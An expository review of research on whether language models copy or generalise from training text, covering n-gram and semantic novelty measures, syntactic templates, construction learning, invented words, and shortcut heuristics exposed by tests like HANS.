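In *the old cat slept by the warm door*, *slept by the* is a known three-word sequence. For L = 3, the other five words are unique, so the share of unique words is 5/8. For L = 2, only *door* is unique (1/8), and for L = 4, every word is (8/8). The *Creativity Index* adds up these shares over a range of lengths, so for L from 2 to 4 it would be 1/8 + 5/8 + 8/8 = 1.75.

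Lu and colleagues gave five models, including ChatGPT and OLMo Instruct, the opening sentence of a novel, poem or speech and asked for several paragraphs. They compared the output with published novels, popular modern poems and famous speeches, checking both against RedPajama, a collection of 900 million web documents. Where the human text was already online, they removed documents that copied, quoted or cited it, because otherwise it would match itself and score zero for novelty.

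The human texts scored an average of 66.2% higher than the models' texts, with gaps of 52.2% for novels, 31.1% for poems and 115.3% for speeches. Preference training lowered the models' scores by an average of 30.1%. Asking ChatGPT to be bold and creative made no significant difference.

Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about one model. They combine originality, meaning the share of new n-grams, with a quality grade from GPT-4o. Both run from 0 to 1, and the novelty score is their harmonic mean:

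novelty = 2 × originality × quality / (originality + quality)

This average stays low if either number is low. A shuffled sentence with an originality of 1 and a quality of 0.05 would score about 0.10.

The researchers tested OLMo-7B before and after instruction and preference training. For single lines of poetry, the human reference lines had an average novelty of 0.363 for five-word sequences, and OLMo-7B-Instruct's lines scored 0.594. The model's short stories scored slightly above the reference stories for sequences of four and five words, but its answers to problems that require using household objects in unusual ways scored well below the reference answers. The story result is weak evidence of how the model compares with people, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the reference stories, which came from the TinyStories dataset.

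The quality grade does not explain the poetry result, although developers train chatbots to produce text that graders like. The human lines and the model's lines had almost the same quality (0.626 and 0.617), but the share of new 5-grams was 36% for people and 71% for the model. The choice of human writers probably matters more. Lu and colleagues compared models with professional authors and famous speakers, whereas the poetry dataset contains lines that GPT-4o graded as fairly mediocre. Both results can hold if models write more novel text than the dataset's average contributor but less novel text than professionals such as Hemingway.

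The disagreement about post-training is harder to resolve. Padmakumar and colleagues found that the share of new 5-grams, considered alone, rose after post-training, from 41% to 71% for poetry, but only from 37% to 42% for stories and from 52% to 56% for object use. They suggest that the results may differ because they searched the model's own training text, including the data for its later training stages, while Lu and colleagues searched a general web collection. If post-training makes a model use more phrases that are common online but missing from its own training text, the Creativity Index will fall even though the model is not copying more of its training text.

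The tasks also differ, because a post-trained model has been trained to follow instructions like "write a line of poetry about the sea", while the base model had to infer the task from five examples. The finding that post-training raises novelty also comes from a single pair of models, so it is weak evidence about post-training in general.

### Unusual wording and creative writing

In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether new word sequences are a sign of creativity, as the name *Creativity Index* suggests. They had 26 professional writers read 50 passages of *New Yorker* fiction and 50 passages by two OLMo models, and judge selected expressions. An expression counted as creative if it made sense on its own, made sense in context and struck the writer as original. The researchers compared these judgements with how unusual each expression's wording was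 relative to OLMo's training text.

Writers were more likely to judge an expression creative when its wording was unusual. An increase of one standard deviation in unusualness roughly doubled the odds. About 91% of the judgements on the most unusual quarter of expressions still did not count them as creative. This is partly because the writers found only about 7% of all the selected expressions original, so most expressions in any large group would not be judged creative. A quarter of the creative expressions had less unusual wording than average, including the line "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers".

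In the OLMo models' passages, more unusual expressions were less likely to make sense in context, and the effect was stronger for the larger and newer model. A smaller test with GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 found a similar trend, but it was not statistically significant. One of GPT-5's least successful phrases described a whisper "that embarrassed the chairs". Saakyan and colleagues found no such effect in the human-written *New Yorker* fiction.

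*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared the Creativity Index with human ratings of 200 short stories, half written by people and half by five recent models. The index's correlation with rated creativity was 0.07, close to zero. The raters found the two groups of stories about equally creative, with an average of 3.16 for the human stories and 3.27 for the machine stories.

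When Saakyan and colleagues tested the Creativity Index on pairs of passages written in the style of famous authors, it predicted which passage expert writers preferred. But readers won't necessarily find a model's low-scoring stories derivative or its high-scoring ones original.

### Copying an idea in new words

Suppose the model in the invented example had output *the elderly hound dozed beside the entrance*. None of this sentence's bigrams occur in the training text, so an n-gram search would give it a perfect novelty score, even though it means the same thing as the first training sentence.

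Lu and colleagues partly address this by also counting close paraphrases as matches. For novels, this widened the gap between people and models from 52.2% to 102.5%. So some of the models' long sequences that look new are rewordings of text on the web.

Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, searched by meaning through the entire pretraining text of SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small open models. They used an embedding model, which turns a passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. If φ(y) is the list for an output y and φ(d) the list for a training passage d, the novelty of y is the smallest value of

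1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d))

over all training passages, where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It is near 1 when they point in nearly the same direction.

The researchers retrieved the 100 closest training passages for each output. They then cut the output into chunks of 50 to 500 tokens and compared each chunk with those passages more carefully. They divided the resulting similarity by the median similarity for human text on the same kind of task. A score of 1 means the output is as close to the training text as human writing is, and a higher score means it is closer.

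When the models continued a 1,000-token passage, SmolLM scored about 1 and SmolLM2 slightly more. Without a passage to continue, both stayed closer to their training text, though usually less so in longer chunks. The researchers conclude that models draw on training text over much longer stretches than word matching suggests. On question-answering, maths and rewriting tasks, the larger SmolLM2 models were less novel than the smaller ones. Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern for word sequences. But the largest model in the study has only 1.7 billion weights, and nobody knows how far the results apply to current chatbots.

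Davydov and colleagues also report that instruction tuning makes answers more novel, even when they count only correct answers. One of their examples shows how hard this is to interpret. Asked what happens if you swallow gum, the base model answered that it is not harmful, and this answer scored 4.88. The instruction-tuned model's warning of a digestive blockage scored 0.51, which counts as far more novel. The researchers treated both answers as correct, but the reference answer is that the gum passes through. The warning may be further from the training text partly because it is more misleading.

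The effect of instruction tuning could also arise because the index covers the pretraining text but not the instruction-tuning examples. If a tuned model took its phrasing or content from those examples, the search would miss the source and count the answer as new.

Two stories can also share a plot without sharing any sentence, even in paraphrase. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) gave ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, prompts that people had answered on a Reddit writing forum. Annotators read one story and decided which of two others had the more similar narrative. When the first story was by a model and the other two were by a different model and a person, they chose the model's story 91% of the time. That figure comes from only 28 comparisons, but a much larger automated comparison gave a similar result.

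Thennal D K and Hatzel compared these stories with each other and not with training text, so the similarity between the stories is not direct evidence of copying. A model could in principle produce a new plot and then reuse it every time. N-gram novelty would not detect this repetition, because each story can use new wording.

A sentence can also express something new without containing any new bigrams. *The old dog slept on the cat* has no new bigrams relative to the invented training text, but neither training sentence has a similar meaning. Short matches are therefore poor evidence that a model has copied an idea. A match of several hundred words is much better evidence, because copying a passage's wording also copies its meaning. For matches of intermediate length, someone has to read both texts and decide whether the idea is the same.

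## Reuse of grammatical patterns

The sentences *the old cat slept by the warm door* and *a young lawyer waited for a late train* have no words in common, so an n-gram search would find no overlap. But their grammar is identical, as we can see by labelling each word with its part of speech.

| First sentence | Second sentence | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|
| the | a | determiner |
| old | young | adjective |
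| cat | lawyer | noun |
| slept | waited | past-tense verb |
| by | for | preposition |
| the | a | determiner |
| warm | late | adjective |
| door | train | noun |

A *syntactic template* is a sequence of these labels, called tags, that recurs often in a collection of texts, even when the words differ. Shaib and colleagues used a program to assign each word one of 36 tags, then kept the 100 most frequent sequences of four to eight tags. In the film-review data, the rarest of these occurred four times.

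A shared sequence of part-of-speech tags is much weaker evidence of copying than a shared sequence of words. A set of 36 tags allows about 2.2 billion sequences of six, while a vocabulary of 30,000 words allows about 7 × 10²⁶. English grammar also rules out many tag sequences and makes others extremely common. Anyone who writes English will often put a determiner, an adjective and a noun after a preposition without copying the pattern from a particular text.

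Templates also differ from constructions, which linguists define as learned pairings of a grammatical form with a meaning or use. *He hammered the metal flat* and *he ate the fish raw* have the same tags but are different constructions. The first is a resultative, because the hammering made the metal flat, and the second is a depictive, because the fish was already raw when he ate it. A single construction can also have several tag sequences. For example, *let alone* can join two nouns (*shrimp, let alone squid*) or two adjectives (*strong, let alone conclusive*). We therefore can't tell from counting tags whether a model has learned what a construction means.

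### How often models use templates

Shaib and colleagues collected summaries from eight instruction-tuned models in the OLMo, Mistral, Llama and Alpaca families, and from GPT-4o. The models summarized film reviews, medical evidence and news articles, with 500 examples of each. The table shows the share of texts that contain at least one six-tag template.

| Text | Film reviews | Medical reviews | News |
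|---|---|---|---|
| Model summaries, average | about 95% | 88.3% | 89.6% |
| Human summaries | 46.4% | 83.3% | 36.0% |
| Source documents | 29.3% | 98.5% | 98.4% |

For film reviews, the paper compares the models' 95% with 38% for human text, which is the average for human summaries and source documents. Models and people differ little on medical reviews, probably because people also write these to a formula. For example, they often say that there is insufficient evidence to judge a treatment.

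The film comparison is less informative than it looks because the texts differ in length. The human summaries average 25 words, and the models' summaries average between 93 and 204. A 25-word text contains 20 sequences of six tags. If each sequence has the same independent chance of being a template, that chance must be about 3.1% for 46.4% of the texts to contain one. A 100-word text contains 95 sequences, so the chance that it has at least one template is

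1 − (1 − 0.031)⁹⁵ ≈ 95%

This matches the models' average. The calculation is crude, since templates probably cluster in some texts, but it shows that length alone could produce a gap this large. The source documents for the film summaries don't fit this explanation. They average 668 words but contain templates less often than the short human summaries, while news articles of 515 words almost always contain one. Shaib and colleagues do not explain this difference, and it makes the 38% figure hard to interpret.

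Dividing the number of templates by the number of words adjusts for length. In the film data, human summaries have 0.040 templates per word. OLMo (0.041), GPT-4o (0.041) and Mistral (0.043) are close to that, but Llama 2 70B has 0.123 and Llama 3 70B has 0.151. In the medical data, seven of the nine models use fewer templates per word than people do. For news, every model uses more than the human summaries (0.024 to 0.042, against 0.013), though the articles have 0.020.

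Another of their measures gives better evidence that models repeat grammatical patterns. They compressed each collection of tags with gzip, a program that saves space by storing repeated strings only once, and divided the original size by the compressed size. More repetitive text has a higher ratio. In all three datasets, every model's output had a higher ratio than the source documents, which are much longer and so offer more chances for repetition. For film reviews, the models' ratios ranged from 6.11 to 6.87, compared with 5.82 for the source documents. For news, the lowest model ratio was 5.59, only slightly above the source documents' 5.54.

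Part of this difference may arise because many people wrote the source documents, while a single model wrote each set of summaries. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) found human-written news more grammatically diverse than the output of any model it examined. But it also found that human authors differ more from each other than from a model, so a model resembles an average author. In *Domain Regeneration* (2025), models produced new text in the same domain as a set of human texts. The models' sentences varied less in complexity and included fewer of the rare, extreme cases found in the human writing. Both studies support the claim that models use a narrower range of grammar than people as a group, but neither shows that the models copied this grammar from particular texts.

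Changing the decoding method had little effect on templates. At every temperature and top-p setting that Shaib and colleagues tried with OLMo, between 95.8% and 97.8% of the film summaries contained a template. When the prompt asked for creativity, the rate was 96.2% for OLMo and 99.6% for GPT-4o. However, a rate this close to 100% has little room to change. The compression ratio fell somewhat, from 6.45 with greedy decoding to 6.14 at a temperature of 0.95.

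### The 76% figure

According to the paper's abstract, 76% of the templates in model-generated text can be found in pretraining data, "compared to only 35% of human-authored text". The abstract of the version Shaib and colleagues published at a conference in November 2024 has the same wording. If the comparison were right, it would be strong evidence that models depend on the grammar of their training text in a way that people don't.

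The body of the paper makes a different comparison, between OLMo's templates (75%) and randomly sampled sequences that are not templates (34%). It does not report a search for templates taken from human writing.

Shaib and colleagues counted a template as found only if it was among the 50,000 most common six-tag sequences in a random sample of 10 billion tokens from Dolma, OLMo's pretraining text. Less common templates counted as missing even if they occurred in the sample. So the share of templates that occur somewhere in Dolma's three trillion tokens is probably well above 75%, and may be close to 100%.

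The more serious problem is that the comparison is close to circular. Templates are by definition the most frequent sequences in the model's output, and the list contains the most frequent sequences in a huge sample of mostly English text. We would expect these to overlap for any writer of English. If someone looked up the 100 most common words in a new novel in a list of the 5,000 most common English words, nearly all of them would be there, because they would be words like *the* and *of*. Words picked at random from the rest of the novel would be there less often. This difference would not be evidence that the novelist had copied the common words from the texts used to compile the list.

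The same selection helps explain why the templates rank so high in the pretraining sample, with a median rank of about 338, compared with 9,651 for the other sequences. The selection also weakens the example of OLMo's film summaries, where 33 of the 35 repeated patterns occur in the training text.

A fair control would apply the whole procedure to human writing. Researchers would collect human summaries of the same films, written after Dolma was compiled, and match them to the model's summaries in length and number. They would then extract the 100 most frequent tag sequences and check them against the same list. If about 75% of these human templates were also on the list, the figure for OLMo would not be evidence of copying, but a much lower share would support the abstract's claim. No later study appears to have made this comparison.

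Shaib and colleagues also examined when OLMo learned its templates. Using versions of the model saved during training, called checkpoints, they measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. At the first checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens, perplexity was about 200 for the words that fill a template and about 500 for random six-word sequences. It remained lower for template text throughout the rest of pretraining. This makes it unlikely that instruction tuning introduced the templates, but the same result would also be expected if a model learns common patterns before rare ones.

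### Memorized passages with changed words

A match of 50 tags is rarely a coincidence, unlike a match of six. Shaib and colleagues used long matches to look for passages that a model has memorized and slightly reworded. They ran the standard extraction test on OLMo-7B, using some of the passages repeated most often in Dolma. In their looser test, a passage counts as memorized if the model's continuation has the same sequence of tags as the original, even if some words differ.

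On average, 5.3% of the passages matched word for word and 6.4% matched in their tags. The 6.4% includes the exact copies, so matching by tags adds only about one percentage point. In one passage that matched only in its tags, OLMo reproduced a property listing but changed the rents. In another, it replaced *owner* with *proprietor* and *marketing consultant* with *advisor*.

These cases are much better evidence of copying than short templates. Still, some of the reworded passages may be exact copies of a different source. One of the originals contains the phrase "quartiers of irritation", which looks like the output of software that swaps words for synonyms to disguise copied web pages. If Dolma contains several such versions of a page, OLMo may have reproduced one of the others. The percentages also apply only to heavily repeated passages, so we can't use them to estimate how much of Dolma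 the model memorized.

### New sentences built from familiar combinations

McCoy and colleagues looked at whole sentences as well as short patterns. They ran parsers, programs that work out a sentence's grammatical structure, on the training text and the output of their four models. Then they counted the new structures in the output, using the same standard as for n-grams. They checked the parsers' errors by hand and reported numbers only for the four features that the parsers handled well enough.

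The table shows three of these. The tree is the full grammatical structure of a sentence without its words. A word-to-word relation is a pair of words and the grammatical link between them, such as *cat* as the subject of *slept*.

| Text | New tag sequence for the whole sentence | New tree | New word-to-word relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, Wikipedia | 75% | 76% | 13% |
| LSTM | 77% | 78% | 7% |
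| Transformer | 75% | 75% | 8% |
| Transformer-XL | 74% | 74% | 7% |
| Human, web text | 59% | 61% | 5% |
| GPT-2 | 62% | 64% | 3% |

Transformer-XL's sentences have a structure seen in no training sentence 74% of the time, so the model does not merely put new words into complete sentence patterns it has stored. But the figure for human text is almost the same. We should expect a high figure because long sentences can vary in so many places that few share their whole structure with another sentence.

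The models produced novel word-to-word relations at only about half the rate that people did. Some of this gap may come from the decoding method, since top-40 sampling excludes many unusual combinations. The models did not always limit words to the grammatical roles they had in training, and used some nouns as direct objects that never appear as direct objects in the training text.

These results are compatible with the high template rates, because a 25-word sentence can consist entirely of common six-tag sequences and still have an overall structure that no training sentence has.

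### A construction removed from the training text

It is hard to tell from a model's output alone whether the model needed to see a pattern to learn it. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024) tested this by training new models on text from which one pattern had been removed. The pattern was the English construction in *a beautiful five days*, where *a* goes with a plural noun and the adjective comes before the number.

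They trained small models on a corpus of 100 million words, an amount comparable to what a person encounters while learning a language. The construction occurs in only about 0.02% of its sentences. The test had 2,027 examples that people had rated as clearly acceptable and that do not occur in the corpus. For each one, the model had to score the correct phrase above all four altered versions, which for *a beautiful five days* would be:

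- *a five beautiful days*
- *beautiful five days*
- *a five days*
- *a beautiful days*

Guessing would succeed in all four comparisons 6.25% of the time. To prevent common words from deciding the result, the researchers compared the model's probability for a phrase C with the probability expected from word frequencies alone:

score(C) = (1 / number of tokens in C) × ln(P_model(C | preceding words) / P_frequency(C))

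Models trained on the full corpus got about 70% right. Models trained without the 2,448 detected examples of the construction still got 47% right. Simple models based on counts of two- or four-word sequences got 0%, so short word sequences cannot explain the result.

The search for examples may have missed a few. To see whether this mattered, Misra and Mahowald put 300 examples into an ungrammatical order and trained models on those along with the rest. The models hardly improved on the ungrammatical order, so a few hundred missed examples probably make little difference. In another version, they changed every example to an order like *five beautiful a days*. The resulting models scored 37% on that order and about 43% on the real construction, even though only the altered order was in their training text.

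The models seem to have learned the construction partly from more common, related ones. Phrases like *a few days* and *five miles is a long way* also treat a plural amount as a single unit. When the researchers also removed such phrases from the training data, the probability the models gave the unseen construction fell by 36.5% on average. Removing a large amount of unrelated text had a smaller effect.

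This is good evidence that a model can learn a grammatical pattern without copying examples of it. But the experiment covers only one English construction and small models. It also tests only the form, so a model could pass by assigning *a beautiful five days* a higher probability than the alternatives without representing what the phrase means.

### Invented words

Models also extend patterns within words, and they could do this in at least two ways. A model could apply a rule, such as adding *-s* to form a plural, or it could work by analogy with similar words it has stored. McCoy and colleagues found signs of both in GPT-2's output. GPT-2 wrote *LHAWs* after *LHAW* had appeared earlier in the document, although *LHAW* is missing from its training text. This looks like a rule, because the model had no stored knowledge of the word to compare with others. But GPT-2 also turned *torero*, a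 bullfighter, into *tearro* and *tornro*, as if the word contained the past tense of *tear*. This looks more like analogy, because no rule of English produces these forms.

In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024), Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues tested the two explanations on GPT-J, which was trained on the Pile. They invented 200 adjectives, such as *friquish* and *cormasive*, and checked whether the model was more likely to turn each into a noun with *-ity* or with *-ness*. They then fitted two simpler programs to the adjectives and nouns in the Pile, one that infers rules and one that compares a new word with stored examples.

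For adjectives ending in *-able* and *-ish*, whose nouns are formed very regularly, both programs matched GPT-J equally well. For the less regular *-ous* adjectives, the best version of the analogy program matched 70.3% of GPT-J's choices and the best rule program matched 65.7%. For *-ive* adjectives, they matched 68.8% and 66.2%, a difference that is not statistically significant.

GPT-J was more confident about a noun that occurs over 100 times in the Pile than about one that occurs ten times or fewer, even for nouns formed from adjectives with endings like *-less*, which almost always take *-ness*. If the model produced these nouns purely by rule, their frequency should not matter. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J uses analogy even for regular words. But a model that applied a rule and also stored common words might show a similar effect, so the evidence against rules seems weaker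 than the evidence for storage.

People also seem to form these nouns by analogy. Earlier research indicates that they are guided by how many different words follow a pattern, whereas GPT-J gave more weight to how often a word occurs. Among adjectives ending in *-lative*, 88 have a noun in *-ity* in the Pile and 27 have one in *-ness*, so the number of different words favours *pepulativity* as the noun for the invented adjective *pepulative*. But *manipulativeness* alone occurs 1,544 times, and GPT-J preferred *pepulativeness*.

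Hofmann and colleagues also asked 22 English speakers to make the same choices. GPT-J agreed with the majority on 63.2% of choices for *-ive* adjectives and 50.3% for *-ous* adjectives, while GPT-4 agreed on only 44% and 40%. With two options and 50 adjectives per ending, GPT-4's scores are not clearly different from guessing. So these models produced new words by drawing on stored ones, which differs from both copying and how people did it.

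### Whether models learn what a construction means

A model may use a construction correctly without representing its meaning. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) reported that a small model trained on a human-scale corpus learned the form of *let alone* but not what it implies. However, the paper's test sentences were odd. For example, in *I couldn't lift the orange crate, let alone the green crate*, the colours don't suggest which crate is harder to lift.

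In *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) made a better test and gave it to 36 models. The test uses *let alone* and the similar phrases *much less*, *not to mention* and *never mind*. For example, *I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one* implies that the tiny rock is easier to lift, so a model that has learned the construction should favour a follow-up with *easier* over one with *harder*.

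But a model could favour *easier* just because tiny rocks usually are easier to lift. The researchers therefore replaced *let alone* with *or*, which implies nothing about difficulty, and compared the results. For each version they computed

Δ = surprisal of the *harder* sentence − surprisal of the *easier* sentence

where surprisal is −ln p, the same quantity as the penalty in pretraining. Suppose Δ is 1.0 with *or* and 1.7 with *let alone*. The model then counts as correct, because the construction has moved its prediction in the right direction. The test also includes sentences like *I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one*, where the construction implies something implausible.

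Several modestly sized open models passed the tests of meaning, including some with fewer than 400 million weights. Every model trained on a human-scale corpus failed them. Models with available checkpoints learned the form first and the meaning much later, along with some kinds of knowledge about the world. Early in training, their predictions often followed what is usually true instead of what the construction implies. Even a small shift in probability counts as a pass, so passing shows that a model is sensitive to the meaning, but not that the meaning would decide its answer.

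How often a model sees a phrase used as the construction seems to matter. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) examined small models whose training text contains *much less* 765 times and *let alone* 439 times. Almost all uses of *let alone* are the construction, compared with only about 13% of uses of *much less*, which mostly appears in phrases like *much less expensive*. This difference was related to what the models learned about each phrase.

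Larger models have done well on constructions with common meanings and badly when the same form has a rarer meaning. *Beyond Memorization: Assessing Semantic Generalization in Large Language Models Using Phrasal Constructions* (Scivetti, Torgbi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell if one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. One test used eight common constructions with unusual words, as in *I brushed my hair smooth*. The other used constructions that look the same as five of these but mean something different. For example, *a famous emperor buried scholars alive* has the form of the resultative but is a depictive, so it contradicts the statement that burying the scholars caused them to be alive.

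| | Common constructions | Same form, different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 58% |
| o1-preview | 90% | 46% |
| Llama 3 70B | 74% | 52% |
| Human | 90% | 83% |

The human figures come from agreement between annotators. For the common constructions, the researchers revised test items until agreement reached 90%, which makes this baseline somewhat generous. The harder test also seems to have only about 100 items, so the differences between the models may be due to chance. The gap between models and people is too large to be due to chance, but all three models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

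According to *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning* (2025), models tend to misinterpret unusual depictive sentences as resultatives, which are more common. Under that interpretation, the emperor example would mean that the burial brought the scholars to life.

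## What a heuristic is and how a test exposes one

A model that reads *a famous emperor buried scholars alive* as a resultative may be following the simple rule that an adjective after the object describes the result of the action. The rule usually works, but it fails for this sentence.

A rule like this is a *heuristic*, because a model can apply it without working out what the burial did to the scholars. A *shortcut* is a heuristic that relies on a feature linked to the right answer in the training data, and it fails when that link doesn't hold. A *spurious correlation* is the pattern that makes a shortcut possible, in which a feature and an answer occur together in the data although the feature doesn't make the answer right.

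*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and to base its predictions on how common pneumonia was there. The link between token and disease is a spurious correlation, and the program's use of that link is a shortcut. Finding a spurious correlation in a dataset does not show that a particular model relies on it, because the correlation exists whether or not a model uses it.

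### Why accuracy hides a shortcut

Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions, and a cue, such as the word *not*, points to the right answer on 90 of them. One model answers from the cue alone. Another does the task properly but gets 10% of the questions wrong, regardless of the cue.

| Model | Correct where the cue is right | Correct where the cue is wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the cue | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% |
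| Does the task, with some errors | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 90% |

The two models have the same accuracy. More questions from the same source would not distinguish them, because the cue would be right on about 90% of those too. Geirhos and colleagues show this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with this arrangement, but no better than guessing when the researchers changed the positions.

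We can only tell the two models apart on *conflict items*, where the cue and the right answer differ. The *shortcut rate* is

(conflict items on which the model gives the answer the cue favours) / (all conflict items)

The shortcut rate is 100% for the model that reads only the cue and 10% for the other model. With two possible answers, it equals one minus the accuracy on conflict items. With more than two, a model can also give a wrong answer that the cue doesn't favour, which doesn't count towards the rate.

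Real models may follow a cue only some of the time. Suppose a model follows it on a share *s* of items and does the task with accuracy *a* on the rest. Then

accuracy where the cue is right = s + (1 − s)a

accuracy where the cue is wrong = (1 − s)a

Subtracting the second from the first gives *s*, so the gap between the two accuracies estimates how often the model follows the cue if both groups of items are equally hard. The estimate describes only the model's answers, and researchers have to look inside the model to find out how it computes them.

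### Answering without the premise

A classic case comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It must decide whether the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or possibly true (neutral). To build SNLI, a standard dataset for the task, researchers showed image captions to crowd workers and asked them to write a hypothesis of each kind.

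In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task as intended requires the premise, yet the classifier got 67.0% of SNLI right, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied text, it scored 53.9%, compared with 35.4% for the most common label.

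The classifier could do this because of *annotation artifacts*, patterns that the workers' writing habits left in the data. One worker, given a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, produced a contradiction by writing that she is *not* taking money for them. Many others used negation too, so words like *nobody* and *never* became signs of contradiction. So did *cat*, probably because many of the captions were about dogs. For entailments, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as *dog* with *animal*. The instructions may have encouraged this, since their sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors".

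These results show that the dataset contains spurious correlations. To test whether stronger models relied on them, Gururangan and colleagues split the test items into those the classifier got right (easy) and those it got wrong (hard). The best model they tested, DIIN, scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The drop suggests that DIIN used the artifacts, though the hard items may also be harder in other ways. But 72.7% is more than twice the 33% expected from guessing among three labels, so DIIN must have learned something beyond the classifier's cues.

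Artifacts are hard to remove. If researchers deleted every contradiction containing *no*, the word would become a sign of the other two labels. Replacing the crowd workers with language models doesn't solve the problem either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers could also predict the labels of model-written hypotheses without the premise. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, which suggests the models produce some of the same artifacts.

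### HANS

Some cues involve both sentences. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. If the three labels are equally common, about 96% of the hypotheses that use only premise words are entailed. A model could therefore learn to answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a test called HANS to detect this heuristic and two narrower versions of it. In each example below, the heuristic wrongly predicts that the first sentence entails the second.

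| Heuristic | What it assumes | Example where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A sentence entails anything made up of its words | *The doctor was paid by the actor.* / *The doctor paid the actor.* |
| Subsequence | A sentence entails any unbroken stretch of its words | *The doctor near the actor danced.* / *The actor danced.* |
| Constituent | A sentence entails any complete grammatical unit within it | *If the artist slept, the actor ran.* / *The artist slept.* |

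Training on MultiNLI favors these rules. The lexical overlap heuristic gives the right label for 2,158 training examples and the wrong one for 261, an accuracy of 89% where it applies. About half of the exceptions have a negation only in the premise, as in the premise *I don't care* and the hypothesis *I care*. A model can keep the overlap heuristic and handle these exceptions with a second heuristic about negation.

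McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 sentence pairs from templates. Half of the pairs fit the heuristics and half contradict them. They tested four models trained on MultiNLI. The table shows BERT, the strongest of the four, and DA, which ignores word order.

| Heuristic | BERT, heuristic right | BERT, heuristic wrong | DA, heuristic right | DA, heuristic wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% | 99% | 1% |
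| Subsequence | 99% | 4% | 100% | 2% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% | 97% | 3% |

BERT's shortcut rates on HANS were 84%, 96% and 84%. Guessing would give 50%, because HANS has two possible answers. BERT did not answer "entailment" to everything on the ordinary MultiNLI test, since it scored 84% there and that strategy would get only about a third right. The HANS results alone would not show this, because every HANS hypothesis reuses the premise's words, and a model that always answered "entailment" would produce a similar pattern.

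DA cannot distinguish *the doctor paid the actor* from *the actor paid the doctor*. BERT had done well on other tests that require telling a subject from an object, but it was wrong every time on pairs like *The senators mentioned the artist* and *The artist mentioned the senators*. McCoy and colleagues conclude that BERT probably had the grammatical information, and that the examples in MultiNLI had not clearly shown how to use it for inference.

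Adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data raised BERT's accuracy to 100% in all six categories. Repeating the training with some sentence types left out tested whether BERT had only memorized the templates. BERT still judged every pair with a swapped subject and object correctly, though the added data contained no such pairs. But on passives whose hypotheses did follow, such as *The authors were supported by the tourists* and *The tourists supported the authors*, its accuracy fell from 100% to 0%. The added data still contained passives whose hypotheses did not follow, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut of rejecting all passives.

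### Evidence from newer models

The HANS results come from 2019 models that researchers trained specifically for inference, so we can't apply the numbers to current chatbots. The HANS pairs have also been public since 2019, so a newer model might score well only because it learned from them.

Later tests with different items give some indirect evidence. For example, GPT-4o was less accurate when a familiar grammatical form had a less common meaning. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tended to do better on inference pairs whose sentences shared more wording. This is only a correlation, and pairs with similar wording may simply be easier.

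*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested 29 models on inferences involving words about probability. Overall accuracy ranged from 20.2% to 81.8%, but according to the paper, these figures obscure how the models arrived at their answers. Only nine models beat the random baseline of 0.5 on a second score, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.642) and Claude Opus 4.7 (0.570). This is evidence that accuracy can still overstate competence, but not that these models use the HANS heuristics.

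### Why training favours shortcuts

The training penalty, −ln p, gives a model a strong incentive to learn a cue that is usually right. Take the cue that works on 90 of 100 items, and suppose that both answers are equally common. A model that guesses gives each answer a probability of 0.5, for a penalty of 0.69. A model that always gives the cue's answer a probability of 0.9 has an average penalty of

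0.9 × (−ln 0.9) + 0.1 × (−ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33

The cue alone removes about half of the penalty. If it were right on 99 of 100 items, it would remove 92%, and the model would gain little more from learning to do the task.

Geirhos and colleagues add that training a network to classify items rewards any feature that separates the categories, whether or not it defines them. A network can identify cows by the grass around them and then fail to recognize a cow on a beach. More data of the same kind doesn't necessarily help, because cows usually stand on grass in large photo collections too.

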